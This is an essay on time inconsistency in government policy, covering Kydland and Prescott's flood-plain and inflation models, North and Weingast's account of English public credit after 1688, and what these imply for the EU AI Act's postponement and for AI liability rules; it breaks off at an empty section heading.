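# Time inconsistency and credible state commitment in AI policy

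## Kydland and Prescott on why governments abandon their own best plans

Time inconsistency arises in government policy when the plan that is best at its announcement is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though goals and information have not changed. People who foresee this act on what they expect the government to do, whatever it has announced, so the promise fails from the start. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the problem its standard form and was part of the work for which they shared the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England after 1688 had solved a version of the problem by changing who had to agree before the Crown could break its word. Governments now make similar promises about artificial intelligence, for example to enforce a safety rule once enforcement has become expensive,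 or to leave a successful AI company in private hands.

### The flood plain

The simplest example in the 1977 paper concerns houses on a flood plain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a house there is worth 10 to its owner if a dam protects it, that a flood does 30 of damage without one, and that a dam costs the public 15 per house. Society does best if nobody builds houses there, which leaves everyone at 0. The government therefore announces that it will not build a dam. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away, because the loss of 30 would exceed the benefit of 10.

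Once the houses are built, though, spending 15 on the dam averts a loss of 30, so the government builds it. Prospective owners can predict this, so they build their houses. Society ends up at minus 5 (a benefit of 10 less a cost of 15) instead of 0, even though the government wanted the best for its citizens throughout and made no mistake at any step.

King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, turned this story into a formal game in which every citizen pays the same tax for the dam, wherever he lives. If society consisted of one man, he would stay off the plain, because he would bear the whole cost of the dam himself. With many citizens, no single person's choice changes what the government does, and two outcomes can each sustain themselves. If everyone expects the plain to stay empty, the government won't build the dam, and moving there would be foolish. If everyone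 expects the others to move, the government will build it and tax each citizen regardless, so he may as well move too and take his 10. With the figures above, the government builds once more than half the population lives on the plain. The government's freedom to decide later therefore makes the bad outcome possible, whereas the 1977 paper makes it look certain.

Both papers note that a law against building on the plain would prevent this. A tax that charged the cost of the dam to the residents alone would also prevent it, since each would then pay at least 15 for a benefit of 10. But King also considers a government that sets taxes after people have moved and cares about everyone's welfare equally. That government spreads the cost across the whole population, so people again have a reason to build on the plain.

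Jakarta is a real example of a city that floods often and with growing severity, and its government has proposed a sea wall. In *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, Hsiao (2023) modeled a city where developers and residents consider flood risk, and found that the prospect of public protection keeps people on the coast and limits migration inland even in the long run. Incentives to move inland weaken the effect. These are model estimates, and nobody can observe how Jakarta would have developed if its government had credibly ruled out a wall.

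### Consistent policy and optimal policy

In the 1977 paper's general argument, a government chooses a policy for each period (π₁, π₂ and so on), and private people make decisions (x₁, x₂ and so on). Everybody agrees on a social objective S, which depends on all these policies and decisions. A policy is *consistent* if the choice at each date maximizes S, given past decisions and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way.

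A consistent policy is one that nobody will later have reason to abandon, but it may still be a bad policy. In the flood plain example, the consistent result is houses plus a dam, even though the inconsistent plan of building neither would be better. Discretion, meaning a policymaker's freedom to choose afresh at each date, produces consistent policy. Woodford (2011), in *Principled Policymaking in an Uncertain World*, points out that the discretionary policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper pursues a clear objective and behaves in a fully predictable way. The problem arises because people predict what the policymaker will do.

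With two periods, the government wants to maximise

S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂).

The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how private people respond. Early decisions x₁ depend on later policy π₂ because people look ahead. When the second period arrives, however, x₁ is history. A government choosing π₂ at that point goes on adjusting it until a further small change brings no gain:

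Consistent policy: ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

The two terms are the direct effect of the policy and its effect through what people do in the second period. A government that could fix π₂ at the outset, before anyone had acted, would satisfy a longer condition:

Optimal policy: ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The time inconsistency comes entirely from the additional term. Its factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much expected later policy changes people's early decisions. The bracket measures what that change is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on later private decisions. On the flood plain, people who expect a dam build more houses, which makes society worse off, so the term counts against the dam. By the time the government decides whether to build the dam, the houses are already there, so the term is no longer part of its calculation.

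Consistent and optimal policy coincide when the additional term is zero. That happens if early decisions do not respond to expected policy, or if changes in those decisions have no net effect on S. For example, a town with no land left to build on can safely decide about its dam after the houses are built. In all other cases, the government would do better with a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because whoever makes it will be unable or unwilling to break it.

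### Patents, taxes and inflation

Patents fit the same pattern in reverse. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it without granting a monopoly, but an inventor who expects this has much less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott chose the example partly because nobody finds it puzzling. Economists already compare rules when they think about patents. They ask how long patents in general should last, weighing the incentive to invent against what consumers lose to the monopoly, rather than whether each invention still merits protection.

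Taxes on wealth work similarly. People cannot undo past saving in response to a tax, so a government that needs money will want to tax existing savings first and most heavily. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a simple model in which a government with large enough expenses takes everything, and citizens who foresee this save nothing. The 1977 paper applied the point to a proposal then under debate in the United States to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters argued correctly that the tax could not affect past investment, but investors would expect the government to do it again, and future supplies of oil would suffer.

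The case that made the paper famous was inflation. Suppose that unemployment follows

u = u* + λ(pᵉ − p),

where p is inflation, pᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they set their wages, u* is the natural rate of unemployment (the rate that prevails when nobody is surprised), and λ is a positive number. Inflation above expectations lowers real wages, firms hire, and unemployment falls. The policymaker dislikes both inflation and unemployment and would like unemployment below u*.

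In another invented example, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 percent and the policymaker's target is 4. Each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the policymaker gives squared inflation half the weight of squared unemployment above the target. If wage-setters expect zero inflation, the policymaker does best to create about 0.7 percent, which lowers unemployment to 4.3. Wage-setters anticipate this and expect 0.7, but then the policymaker's best choice is 1.1 percent, and they expect that too. Inflation stops rising at 2 percent, where the harm from a little more would equal the benefit of lower unemployment. Wage-setters now expect the actual rate, so unemployment is 5 percent, as it would have been with stable prices. In the Academy's solved version, inflation under discretion equals λ(1 − k)u*/γ, where λ is the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment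 (here 1), k is the policymaker's target as a fraction of the natural rate u* (here 0.8), and γ is the weight on inflation (here 0.5). A policymaker who cares more about unemployment therefore produces higher inflation without raising employment.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government and its economists learning as they go. In the simulation, economists estimate how firms respond to an investment tax credit, the government chooses the best credit policy given that estimate, firms change their behaviour, and the economists estimate again. In one run, the first two rounds improved performance, but later rounds made it decidedly worse than leaving the credit unchanged, by about as much as if the economy had missed its targets by 10 percent on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the swings grew with each round. Both runs used hand-picked parameters, but whenever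 the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple fixed formula that performed better.

### Telling time inconsistency from other broken promises

Governments break promises for many ordinary reasons. The economist Tesfatsion lists unforeseen disturbances, changed preferences, miscalculated effects and a gap between social and private objectives as circumstances in which inconsistency would surprise nobody. The new finding in the 1970s was that inconsistency can arise without any of these. To keep the reasons apart, we can use one example, a minister who rules out a dam on the flood plain and later builds it, and vary why the minister does so.

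More patience would not fix time inconsistency, because the policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper already weighs the entire future and still builds the flood defenses. It would fix short-sightedness, as when a minister builds them because the election comes before the bill.

Time inconsistency does not require deceit. A minister who announces that there will be no dam may mean it at the time, unlike one who has already signed the construction contract.

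If engineers instead discovered how to build the dam for 4 rather than 15, houses with a dam would leave society 6 better off, and the minister would be right to change course based on this new information. In the original example, she learns nothing new.

Lobbying also differs from time inconsistency. Suppose only a few sheds stand on the plain, so a flood would do 5 of damage, and the minister spends 15 on a dam because a cement company asked her to. That dam is a waste at every date, whereas the dam in the original example is worth its price by the time she builds it.

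Finally, the minister loses office to a rival who values riverside living and always wanted the dam. Here the goals of the people in power have changed. The Academy similarly distinguishes Kydland and Prescott's problem from an older literature, begun by Robert Strotz in 1956, about people whose preferences change over time.

These cases give us a test for time inconsistency. It assumes that the same officials are still in office, that they are honest and patient, and that they have the same goals and face no facts they had not foreseen. If they would still want to depart from their plan because private people have already acted and cannot easily undo what they did, the plan is time inconsistent.

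Applying the test to history is harder because several reasons are usually present at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the 1977 theory with explaining why inflation stayed high in the 1970s while governments kept promising to lower it. In a discussion of the theory's record at a 2002 conference, Greg Mankiw offered another explanation, that central bankers of the 1970s overestimated how much the economy could produce. That would be a factual error that better estimates would have fixed. The inflation figures alone do not show which explanation is right.

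### The argument for rules

Kydland and Prescott concluded in their 1977 paper that policymakers should follow rules and give up discretion. Their conclusion rests on three premises: private actors look ahead, their early choices matter, and the government cannot bind itself merely by announcing what it will do.

The inflation model assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average. Kydland and Prescott conceded that this was open to debate, and cited survey evidence of firms making systematic errors. But they argued that people need only some idea of how policymakers respond to events, not an exact forecast of inflation. Later theory has mostly supported them. Woodford reviews several models in which people forecast imperfectly, and commitment keeps its advantage in each. In Woodford's own model, the advantage grows when the policymaker wants a policy that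 is robust to mistaken expectations. The objection to rational expectations does hold where people pay no attention to future policy.

The premise about early choices needs more care than the 1977 paper gave it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, states two requirements: expectations of later policy must shape current private decisions, and those decisions must affect other people. The flood plain example meets the second because neighbours share the cost of the dam. These requirements don't show how often the problem arises, or how much it matters compared with other causes of government failure. Stokey judges that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure from special interests. If so, the theory explains fewer failures than its fame suggests, though rules might help against the other kinds too.

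Many governments with wide discretion still honour their debts and protect patents, which counts against the claim that governments cannot bind themselves. Stokey attributes this to reputation, because a government that breaks a promise loses the public's expectation that it will behave well in future. A government can also bind itself by delegating decisions. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a country hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew on such research when they reformed their central banks. Lars Svensson, commenting on Stokey's review, thought the main cure was a simpler change, in which central banks stopped aiming for more output than the economy could sustain and so were no longer tempted to surprise people with inflation.

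A government that could not bind itself would gain nothing from adopting a rule, because it could abandon the rule as easily as any other promise. Argentina tied its currency to the dollar through a currency board, about as strict a monetary rule as exists, and could not maintain it. The case for rules therefore assumes that some laws or institutions can bind a government even though announcements cannot.

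A binding rule must be fairly simple if the public is to check it, and a simple rule cannot allow for everything. Woodford treats the financial crisis that began in 2007 as an event for which policymakers had no prepared answer, and which no formula written beforehand would have covered. He proposes that a central bank commit to the targets its interest rate must serve and use judgement about how to reach them, rather than fix in advance which securities it will buy each day or even a formula for the rate. This is sensible, but a general commitment is harder to police because the public can less easily tell judgement from evasion.

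Kocherlakota (2016) argued that discretion serves society better than a rule as long as the central bank's bias toward inflation is small relative to the shocks that no rule can cover. He put the US Federal Reserve's bias at a quarter of a percentage point at most. Events since then have revived support for rules. Clerc reports in a book review that economists who studied the Federal Reserve's conduct between 2020 and 2022 criticised it for keeping interest rates very low while inflation picked up, and recommended policy rules. Their criticism could equally concern bad judgement or time inconsistency.

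Stokey makes a case for rules that holds despite this ambiguity. In her model, households decide whether to invest, knowing that the government may be farsighted or may be short-sighted and seize what it needs from capital. A fixed cap on the capital tax does slightly worse than a farsighted government free to vary the tax as spending rises and falls. But the cap keeps people investing whoever is in power, and in her numerical example it does better than leaving the government free to choose once the chance of a short-sighted government exceeds 40 percent. That threshold is specific to the example, but more generally a well-chosen rule gives up small gains to avoid a large loss. She adds that the loss would be greater with long-lived capital, which stays exposed to every later government.

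### The remedy proposed in 1977

In their final section, Kydland and Prescott recommended that economists compare rules by how well they perform and that the chosen rules be simple enough for everyone to notice a departure. They also wanted institutions that would make the rules slow and hard to change except in emergencies. Their one concrete suggestion was that Congress legislate the rules of monetary and fiscal policy, with a two-year delay before each new rule takes effect.

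The delay works by removing what a government would gain from breaking its commitment. A legislature that wants to profit from wage contracts already signed must announce the new rule and wait, and by the time the rule applies, most workers and firms have renegotiated. The delay therefore protects short commitments better than long ones. Two years' notice of a new tax does little to protect the owner of an oil field that will take twenty years to pay for itself, and a dam finished two years late still protects against most floods. The exception for emergencies is another weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

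In a brief remark about constitutions, Kydland and Prescott also suggested that workers who controlled the government might rationally limit their own power to take capitalists' wealth, whether outright or through taxes. Savers who felt secure would save more, and wages would rise. Kydland and Prescott did not explain what would stop the same majority from repealing the limit once the savings had accumulated.

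## North and Weingast on how England made its promises to lenders credible

In 1617 King James I of England borrowed just under £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years and made the lenders renew the loan each year. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the money until 1628.

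In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast asked how England came to borrow on an unprecedented scale by the end of the seventeenth century. They credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary. They argue that the Crown could then no longer change the terms of its promises without Parliament's agreement.

### Borrowing under the Stuarts

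The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, usually spent more than they collected. They covered the gap partly by selling Crown lands, which reduced their later income. New taxes required Parliament's consent, and Parliament wanted limits on royal power in return. Loans did not require Parliament's consent, so the Crown extracted them by threat and used them much like taxes. In 1626 it imprisoned leading citizens who refused to lend, or forced them to serve abroad.

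James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. Once the first buyers had paid, he gained by selling more titles at a lower price, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220. This is time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because the buyers had acted on the promise and could not undo their purchase.

Charles II, who reigned from 1660, borrowed more successfully than his father and grandfather. But in 1672 he stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt, an episode known as the Stop of the Exchequer. His creditors had to accept long-term claims in place of their short-term notes, and the Crown still owed them much of the interest in 1688.

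### When reputation fails

North and Weingast write that a ruler can make promises credible either by building a record of good conduct or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break the promises. They say history offers very few examples of the first.

A ruler with a good record keeps a promise if the one-time gain from breaking it is smaller than the value of being trusted in future. Suppose that breaking the promise brings a gain of 10, and that trust is worth 2 a year from next year onward. The ruler's discount factor δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year. The promise then holds if

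10 < 2δ/(1 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.9, future trust is worth 18 to the ruler, who repays. At 0.7, it is worth only about 4.7, and the ruler defaults. The ruler switches from defaulting to repaying at a discount factor of about 0.83.

North and Weingast argue that war pushes rulers below that line. A king who may lose his throne this year cares less about the loans he could raise in ten years. War can also discourage default, because a king who expects to need another loan next spring has more to lose by defaulting now. Still, North and Weingast point to a long history of defaults under the strain of major wars.

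Trust can also lose its value when the ruler finds another lender. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. In the example above, if another lender halved the value of trust to 1 a year, its total value would fall to 9 even for the patient ruler, who would then default as well.

Institutions can add the incentive to repay that reputation lacks. If default also brought the impatient ruler an immediate penalty greater than about 5.3, he would repay despite his short horizon. North and Weingast therefore treat constitutional constraints as a supplement to reputation, most useful in the emergencies when reputation fails.

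### The settlement after 1688

The first change required the king to govern with Parliament. He needed its consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and he lost most of his power to make rules by proclamation. Parliament consisted largely of people with wealth to protect, so a king who wanted to default had to persuade the class whose wealth he would be taking. He could still act in an emergency if Parliament agreed.

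Parliament also began to audit how the government spent the money it had granted. Without an audit, a king could have promised to use a tax to repay lenders and then spent the money on something else.

The courts became harder for the Crown to influence. James I had dismissed Chief Justice Coke for ruling against the Crown, and Charles I had dismissed Chief Justice Crew for the same reason. Judges now served during good behaviour, so the Crown could remove a judge only after a criminal conviction or with the agreement of both houses of Parliament.

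Each new long-term loan came with a new tax, which Parliament earmarked by statute for the interest. The king therefore did not decide each year whether to pay. Some of these taxes brought in too little, and in 1698 the government set up a separate fund to cover the shortfalls.

In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large new loan to incorporate as the Bank of England. They took up a third of the loan on the first day and the rest within about two weeks. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Because new loans went through the Bank, and the Bank depended on interest from the old ones, a default would have disabled the institution the government needed for its next loan. An immediate consequence like this can deter an impatient ruler from defaulting.

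### Why the Crown and Parliament kept to the bargain

Nobody stood above the English state to enforce the settlement, so it had to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties had reason to keep to it once it was in place. North and Weingast identify two reasons for King William to comply. Parliament's side had dethroned Charles I and James II and could dethrone him too. It had also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed the main motive for seizing wealth and let him fight the war he wanted against France.

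Parliament's motives were no better than the king's, so it might have abused its power as he had. North and Weingast argue that this was prevented by the number of veto players, meaning people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a rule. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorise it, while independent courts protected existing rights. A group seeking a favour at public expense had to win over the Crown, Parliament and the courts, and members of Parliament disagreed among themselves. England also lacked the administrative machinery to control the economy in detail, because Parliament had dismantled it in 1641. Many groups would have opposed rebuilding it, including merchants who supported the Whigs, the party that dominated government for much of the period.

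The protection had limits. North and Weingast acknowledge that the designers worried far more about restraining the Crown than restraining Parliament, and that the balance between the two weakened as royal power declined in the later eighteenth century. Parliament also had little reason to protect people it did not represent.

### The financial evidence

The main evidence is the growth of public borrowing. North and Weingast assembled the borrowing figures from several sources and offer them as a guide to trends.

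| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Prices (1701 = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 122 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 | 103 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 | 95 |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national output in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697. Prices were slightly lower in 1750 than in 1688, so inflation does not explain the increase. The interest rate on selected long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

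Greater government borrowing, on its own, should have raised interest rates. Because rates fell instead, North and Weingast infer that lenders now thought the government less likely to default. They also note that trading in private securities grew. One part of the market rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million by the early 1710s. They take this growth as a sign that private property had become safer too, though they concede that the evidence is too thin for a major test.

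### Interest rates, property and party

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. In March 1694 the government took one loan at 14 percent and another at 8, so a series that starts from the most expensive loans exaggerates the fall in rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of war and instability. Rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that much of the later fall had causes outside the English constitution. Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

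The historian Stephan Epstein explained the fall differently, as the result of England belatedly adopting the long-term public debt that its rivals already had. In the early 1690s England was paying about 10 percent on short-term loans, while absolutist France could borrow long-term at 5 percent. Sussman's *Financial Developments in London* suggests that modest advances in the city's private finance during the seventeenth century had already helped to lower the cost of capital.

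Gregory Clark questioned whether property had been insecure before 1688. If investors had feared confiscation, they would have demanded higher returns, and those returns should have fallen once the danger passed. Clark studied land, houses and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall. This is good evidence about ordinary property but weaker evidence about the assets a king was most likely to seize, because charities probably held few of them.

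Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, accept that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new constitutional rules made it one. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 asked for frequent parliaments, but a statute from the reign of Edward III had already called for one every year. Parliament had already abolished the royal court of Star Chamber in 1641 and set up a committee to examine the public accounts in 1644. The threat of removal was also old, and it had not stopped Charles I's sons from trying to rule without Parliament after his execution in 1649. The threat was clumsy too, since William could veto laws and suspend a session of Parliament without provoking a rebellion.

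Pincus and Robinson attribute the change to a shift in who held power. Trade had enriched merchants and manufacturers, many of whom supported the Whigs. The Whigs wanted an expensive land war against France and a state strong enough to pay for it. The Tories preferred a cheaper war at sea and tried to destroy the Bank of England in 1696. If the Tories had dominated, the same constitution might have produced far less debt.

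The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2002 that multiple veto players make a government's debts safer only under some partisan conditions. If landowners who pay the taxes behind the debt control both the Crown's ministry and Parliament, they can veto a default in either body but don't want to. If the lenders' allies control even one of the two, they can use its veto to block a default. English financiers evidently cared which party governed. When the Tories took office in 1710, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis, although the constitution had not changed.

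### Cox's alternative account

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues that constitutional reform was important but credits different reforms than North and Weingast do. In Cox's account, the worst promises the Stuarts broke were those made to Parliament about its powers, and most of their subjects' property was fairly safe.

The first reform Cox identifies was to grant taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William received the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five years. Parliament's threat to withhold revenue was stronger when the grant expired sooner. If half a king's income lapses in a year unless Parliament renews it, then at a discount rate of 10 percent the threat is worth about 45 percent of his annual income. If it lapses in eight years, the threat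 is worth about 23 percent. Cox estimates that the threat was actually worth 7 percent for James and 69 percent for William and Mary. Parliament was more willing to grant taxes because it could now punish misuse of the money. Tax receipts were double their earlier average by 1695 and triple by 1700.

Parliament also gained a veto over new borrowing. Cox argues that this mattered more than the veto over default that North and Weingast describe, because Parliament often could not prevent a default by itself. Suppose a tax earmarked for lenders should yield 100 but yields only 80. Paying them in full requires a new tax, which both Crown and Parliament must approve, so either can cause a partial default by refusing. The veto over default still helps when the tax raises enough but the king wants to spend the money on something else.

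A king who could borrow without Parliament's approval could take out a loan and then leave Parliament to choose between new taxes and default. William kept this power until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and part of his customs revenue was about to expire. Lenders already had reason to value Parliament's approval, because the Stop of 1672 had spared the loans that Parliament had authorised.

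The third reform made ministers answerable to Parliament for the king's acts. Forcing out a minister was less risky than cutting off funds, which could lose a war, or deposing the king, which could start one. Parliament's threat to remove a minister was therefore easier to believe.

Cox also responds to the evidence on interest rates. Cox argues that lenders protect themselves from a doubtful borrower mainly by lending less and for shorter periods, because charging more increases what the borrower gains by defaulting. Pincus and Robinson likewise call the interest rates a "red herring". England had no funded long-term debt before 1693, so there is no earlier rate on such debt to compare. It had £1.2 million of this debt in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. The rate on it fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

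This also answers Epstein. France could borrow long-term because its king controlled taxation and could raise more tax if he had to. An English king, however honest, could not promise future taxes on his own. Lenders therefore needed to believe that the borrower would be able and willing to pay, and in England only the Crown and Parliament together could assure them of both.

### How much of the thesis survives

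North and Weingast's central claim, that sharing control over public finance made English promises more credible, holds up best for long-term government loans. War explains why William wanted to borrow, but not why people lent to him voluntarily. The early Stuarts had also wanted money, and had resorted to threats to get it. Parliament also kept authorising large loans in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended.

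The broader claim about property needs narrowing. Cox finds little change in the protection of ordinary property, but a large change in the protection of rights that only the state could grant, such as permission to build a toll road. Investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years up to 1688. Before the Revolution, the king could sell a rival permission to someone else, but afterwards he could do so only through ministers who would have to answer to Parliament for the decision.

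North and Weingast's argument is weakest in explaining why the settlement lasted. Deposing the king was too drastic a response to a late interest payment, and giving more parties a veto would not have protected lenders if all of them had favoured default. Granting taxes for short periods and removing ministers were more plausible everyday sanctions, but they also depended on Parliament being willing to use them. Pincus and Robinson attribute much of that willingness to the Whigs, and concede that much more research is needed on what made the new institutions self-enforcing.

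## Whether governments can commit to AI rules and liability

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked the European Commission for a two-year halt to parts of the EU's AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The next day, spokesman Thomas Regnier said at the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that there would be no pause or grace period, because the deadlines were law. In September, another official told the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). In November, the Commission proposed a postponement, which became law in July 2026.

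### The EU's reasons for the delay

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The companies that provide these systems must manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

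The regulation attributes the delay to late preparation. Technical standards, which show companies how to comply, were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Keeping the original date would therefore have made compliance much more expensive. The regulation also directs the Commission to have its guidance and other support ready in time to avoid further delays.

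Campaigners replied that the Commission should have finished the preparations and left the law unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warns that powerful companies will treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Some technology firms also objected. *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns* (Williams, 2025) quotes one executive who could not tell whether the rules would return unchanged, and another who feared that companies would relax and then rush to comply when the new deadline arrived.

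If the lateness of the standards was new information, the delay would be an ordinary revision and not a case of time inconsistency. It probably was new compared with what legislators expected in 2024, but it was already known by November 2025. At the July briefing, a journalist had pointed out that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026, and Regnier answered that they would be ready when they were ready. Governments were also partly responsible for the lateness because they had not set up the authorities.

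Time inconsistency could have arisen from companies' expectations. A company that expects a postponement puts off its preparations, and once enough companies have done so, enforcing the rules on time becomes too costly. The evidence for this is thin. Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm, reported in April 2026 that 78 percent of enterprises were unprepared, but the figure describes its own clients, and the firm sells help with compliance. The figure also doesn't show whether those clients were waiting for a delay or for the standards. Most likely, late standards started the problem and the expectation of a delay made it worse.

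December 2027 will be a clearer test of whether the EU can commit to its AI rules. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones again because companies are not ready, the delay will be hard to explain by anything other than time inconsistency. But Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* considers it possible that the standards will be late again, given slow progress so far, though the Commission can issue its own specifications instead.

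The delay also has a permanent effect, because a high-risk system on sale before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 can therefore stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

### Why a whole industry can force a delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing for a rule costs a company 4, and that an unprepared company loses 10 if the regulator enforces the rule on time. The company prepares if it thinks the chance of timely enforcement is above 40 percent.

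That chance depends on what other companies do. If one company in a hundred is unprepared, the regulator can take its product off the market and its customers will switch to a competitor. If ninety are unprepared, hospitals and employers have nowhere to switch, so the regulator will prefer to wait. As in King's version of the flood plain, two outcomes can sustain themselves. Companies may all prepare because they expect enforcement, or all wait because they expect a delay. A company that prepared while the others waited gained nothing by spending 4 early, and will be slower to believe the next deadline.

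Staggered deadlines would help. If the duty took effect for ten companies each month, the regulator would never have to act against the whole industry at once, and it could realistically penalise any company that was late.

### Veto players who agree

Veto players do not protect a rule once they all prefer to change it. The Commission could not postpone the duties without the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. If either had refused, the original date would have stood. The two failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts had complained that all three institutions wanted to weaken the Act, though to different extents.

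The Commission wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it declared the standards and other tools ready. Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, and the final agreement set fixed dates, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*.

Kydland and Prescott recommended a two-year delay before new rules take effect. The AI Act gave companies about that long to prepare, but the amendment took effect three days after publication and six days before most of the high-risk duties were due.

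President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This was not time inconsistency, because the people in power had changed and so had their goals. No veto player could stop him, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone. A statute would have better protected the requirement from a change of president, but the EU's experience suggests that it would have given less protection if everyone whose vote was needed to amend it had changed their minds.

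### Liability that may not last

A liability rule is a promise about what will happen after an accident. Suppose a precaution costs an AI company 3 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the company must pay for the whole loss, the precaution saves it 8 in expected damages, so the company takes it. If the law caps its liability at 20, the precaution saves it only 1.6, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company does not take it.

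Now suppose that the law promises full liability but the company thinks there is a probability q that the government will later impose the cap. The expected saving is

8(1 − q) + 1.6q = 8 − 6.4q.

This exceeds the cost of 3 only if q is below about 0.78. A company will therefore take a cheap, effective precaution even when it has considerable doubt about the law. If the precaution cost 6, it would still be worth taking under full liability, but the company would skip it once q passed about 0.31.

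A government has a reason to cap a company's liability after an accident. The cap can no longer affect whether the company took precautions against that accident, and full damages might bankrupt a business that many people depend on. The US Congress acted on similar reasoning within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance.

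Even a reliable government cannot collect 100 from a company that has 20. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies limited assets and the prospect of a government rescue as two reasons a company may stand to lose too little to be careful. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that monitors the main developers. In the example, an insurer that had to cover the full 100 could lower its premium by 8 for a company that took the precaution. Insurance can therefore make up for the company's lack of money, but not for doubts about the government, because an insurer that expected a cap on liability would offer a smaller discount, by the same formula as before.

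The opposite problem arises with a safe harbour, a promise that companies which follow certain rules will not be liable. Suppose a medical AI product would earn its developer 1 and benefit patients by 4, but has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 even after every sensible precaution. Society would gain 3 on average. A liable developer would expect to pay 2 in damages and would not release the product, so the government offers a safe harbour. After a disaster, though, the product already exists and the victims want compensation, so the government is tempted to withdraw its protection. The developer will not release the product if it thinks the chance of withdrawal after a disaster is above one half.

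Recent proposals risk either a later withdrawal of protection for developers or a later weakening of their liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, offered developers a safe harbour when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish technical documentation. Patients could still sue the doctor, which would ease the pressure to withdraw the protection after an accident. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let people sue developers over defective systems, but it would deter developers less if they expected a later cap on liability. In Europe, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. The directive had never become law, so the withdrawal broke no commitment, but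 it gave companies one more reason to doubt that stricter liability will arrive or last.

### A speed limit the regulator would keep

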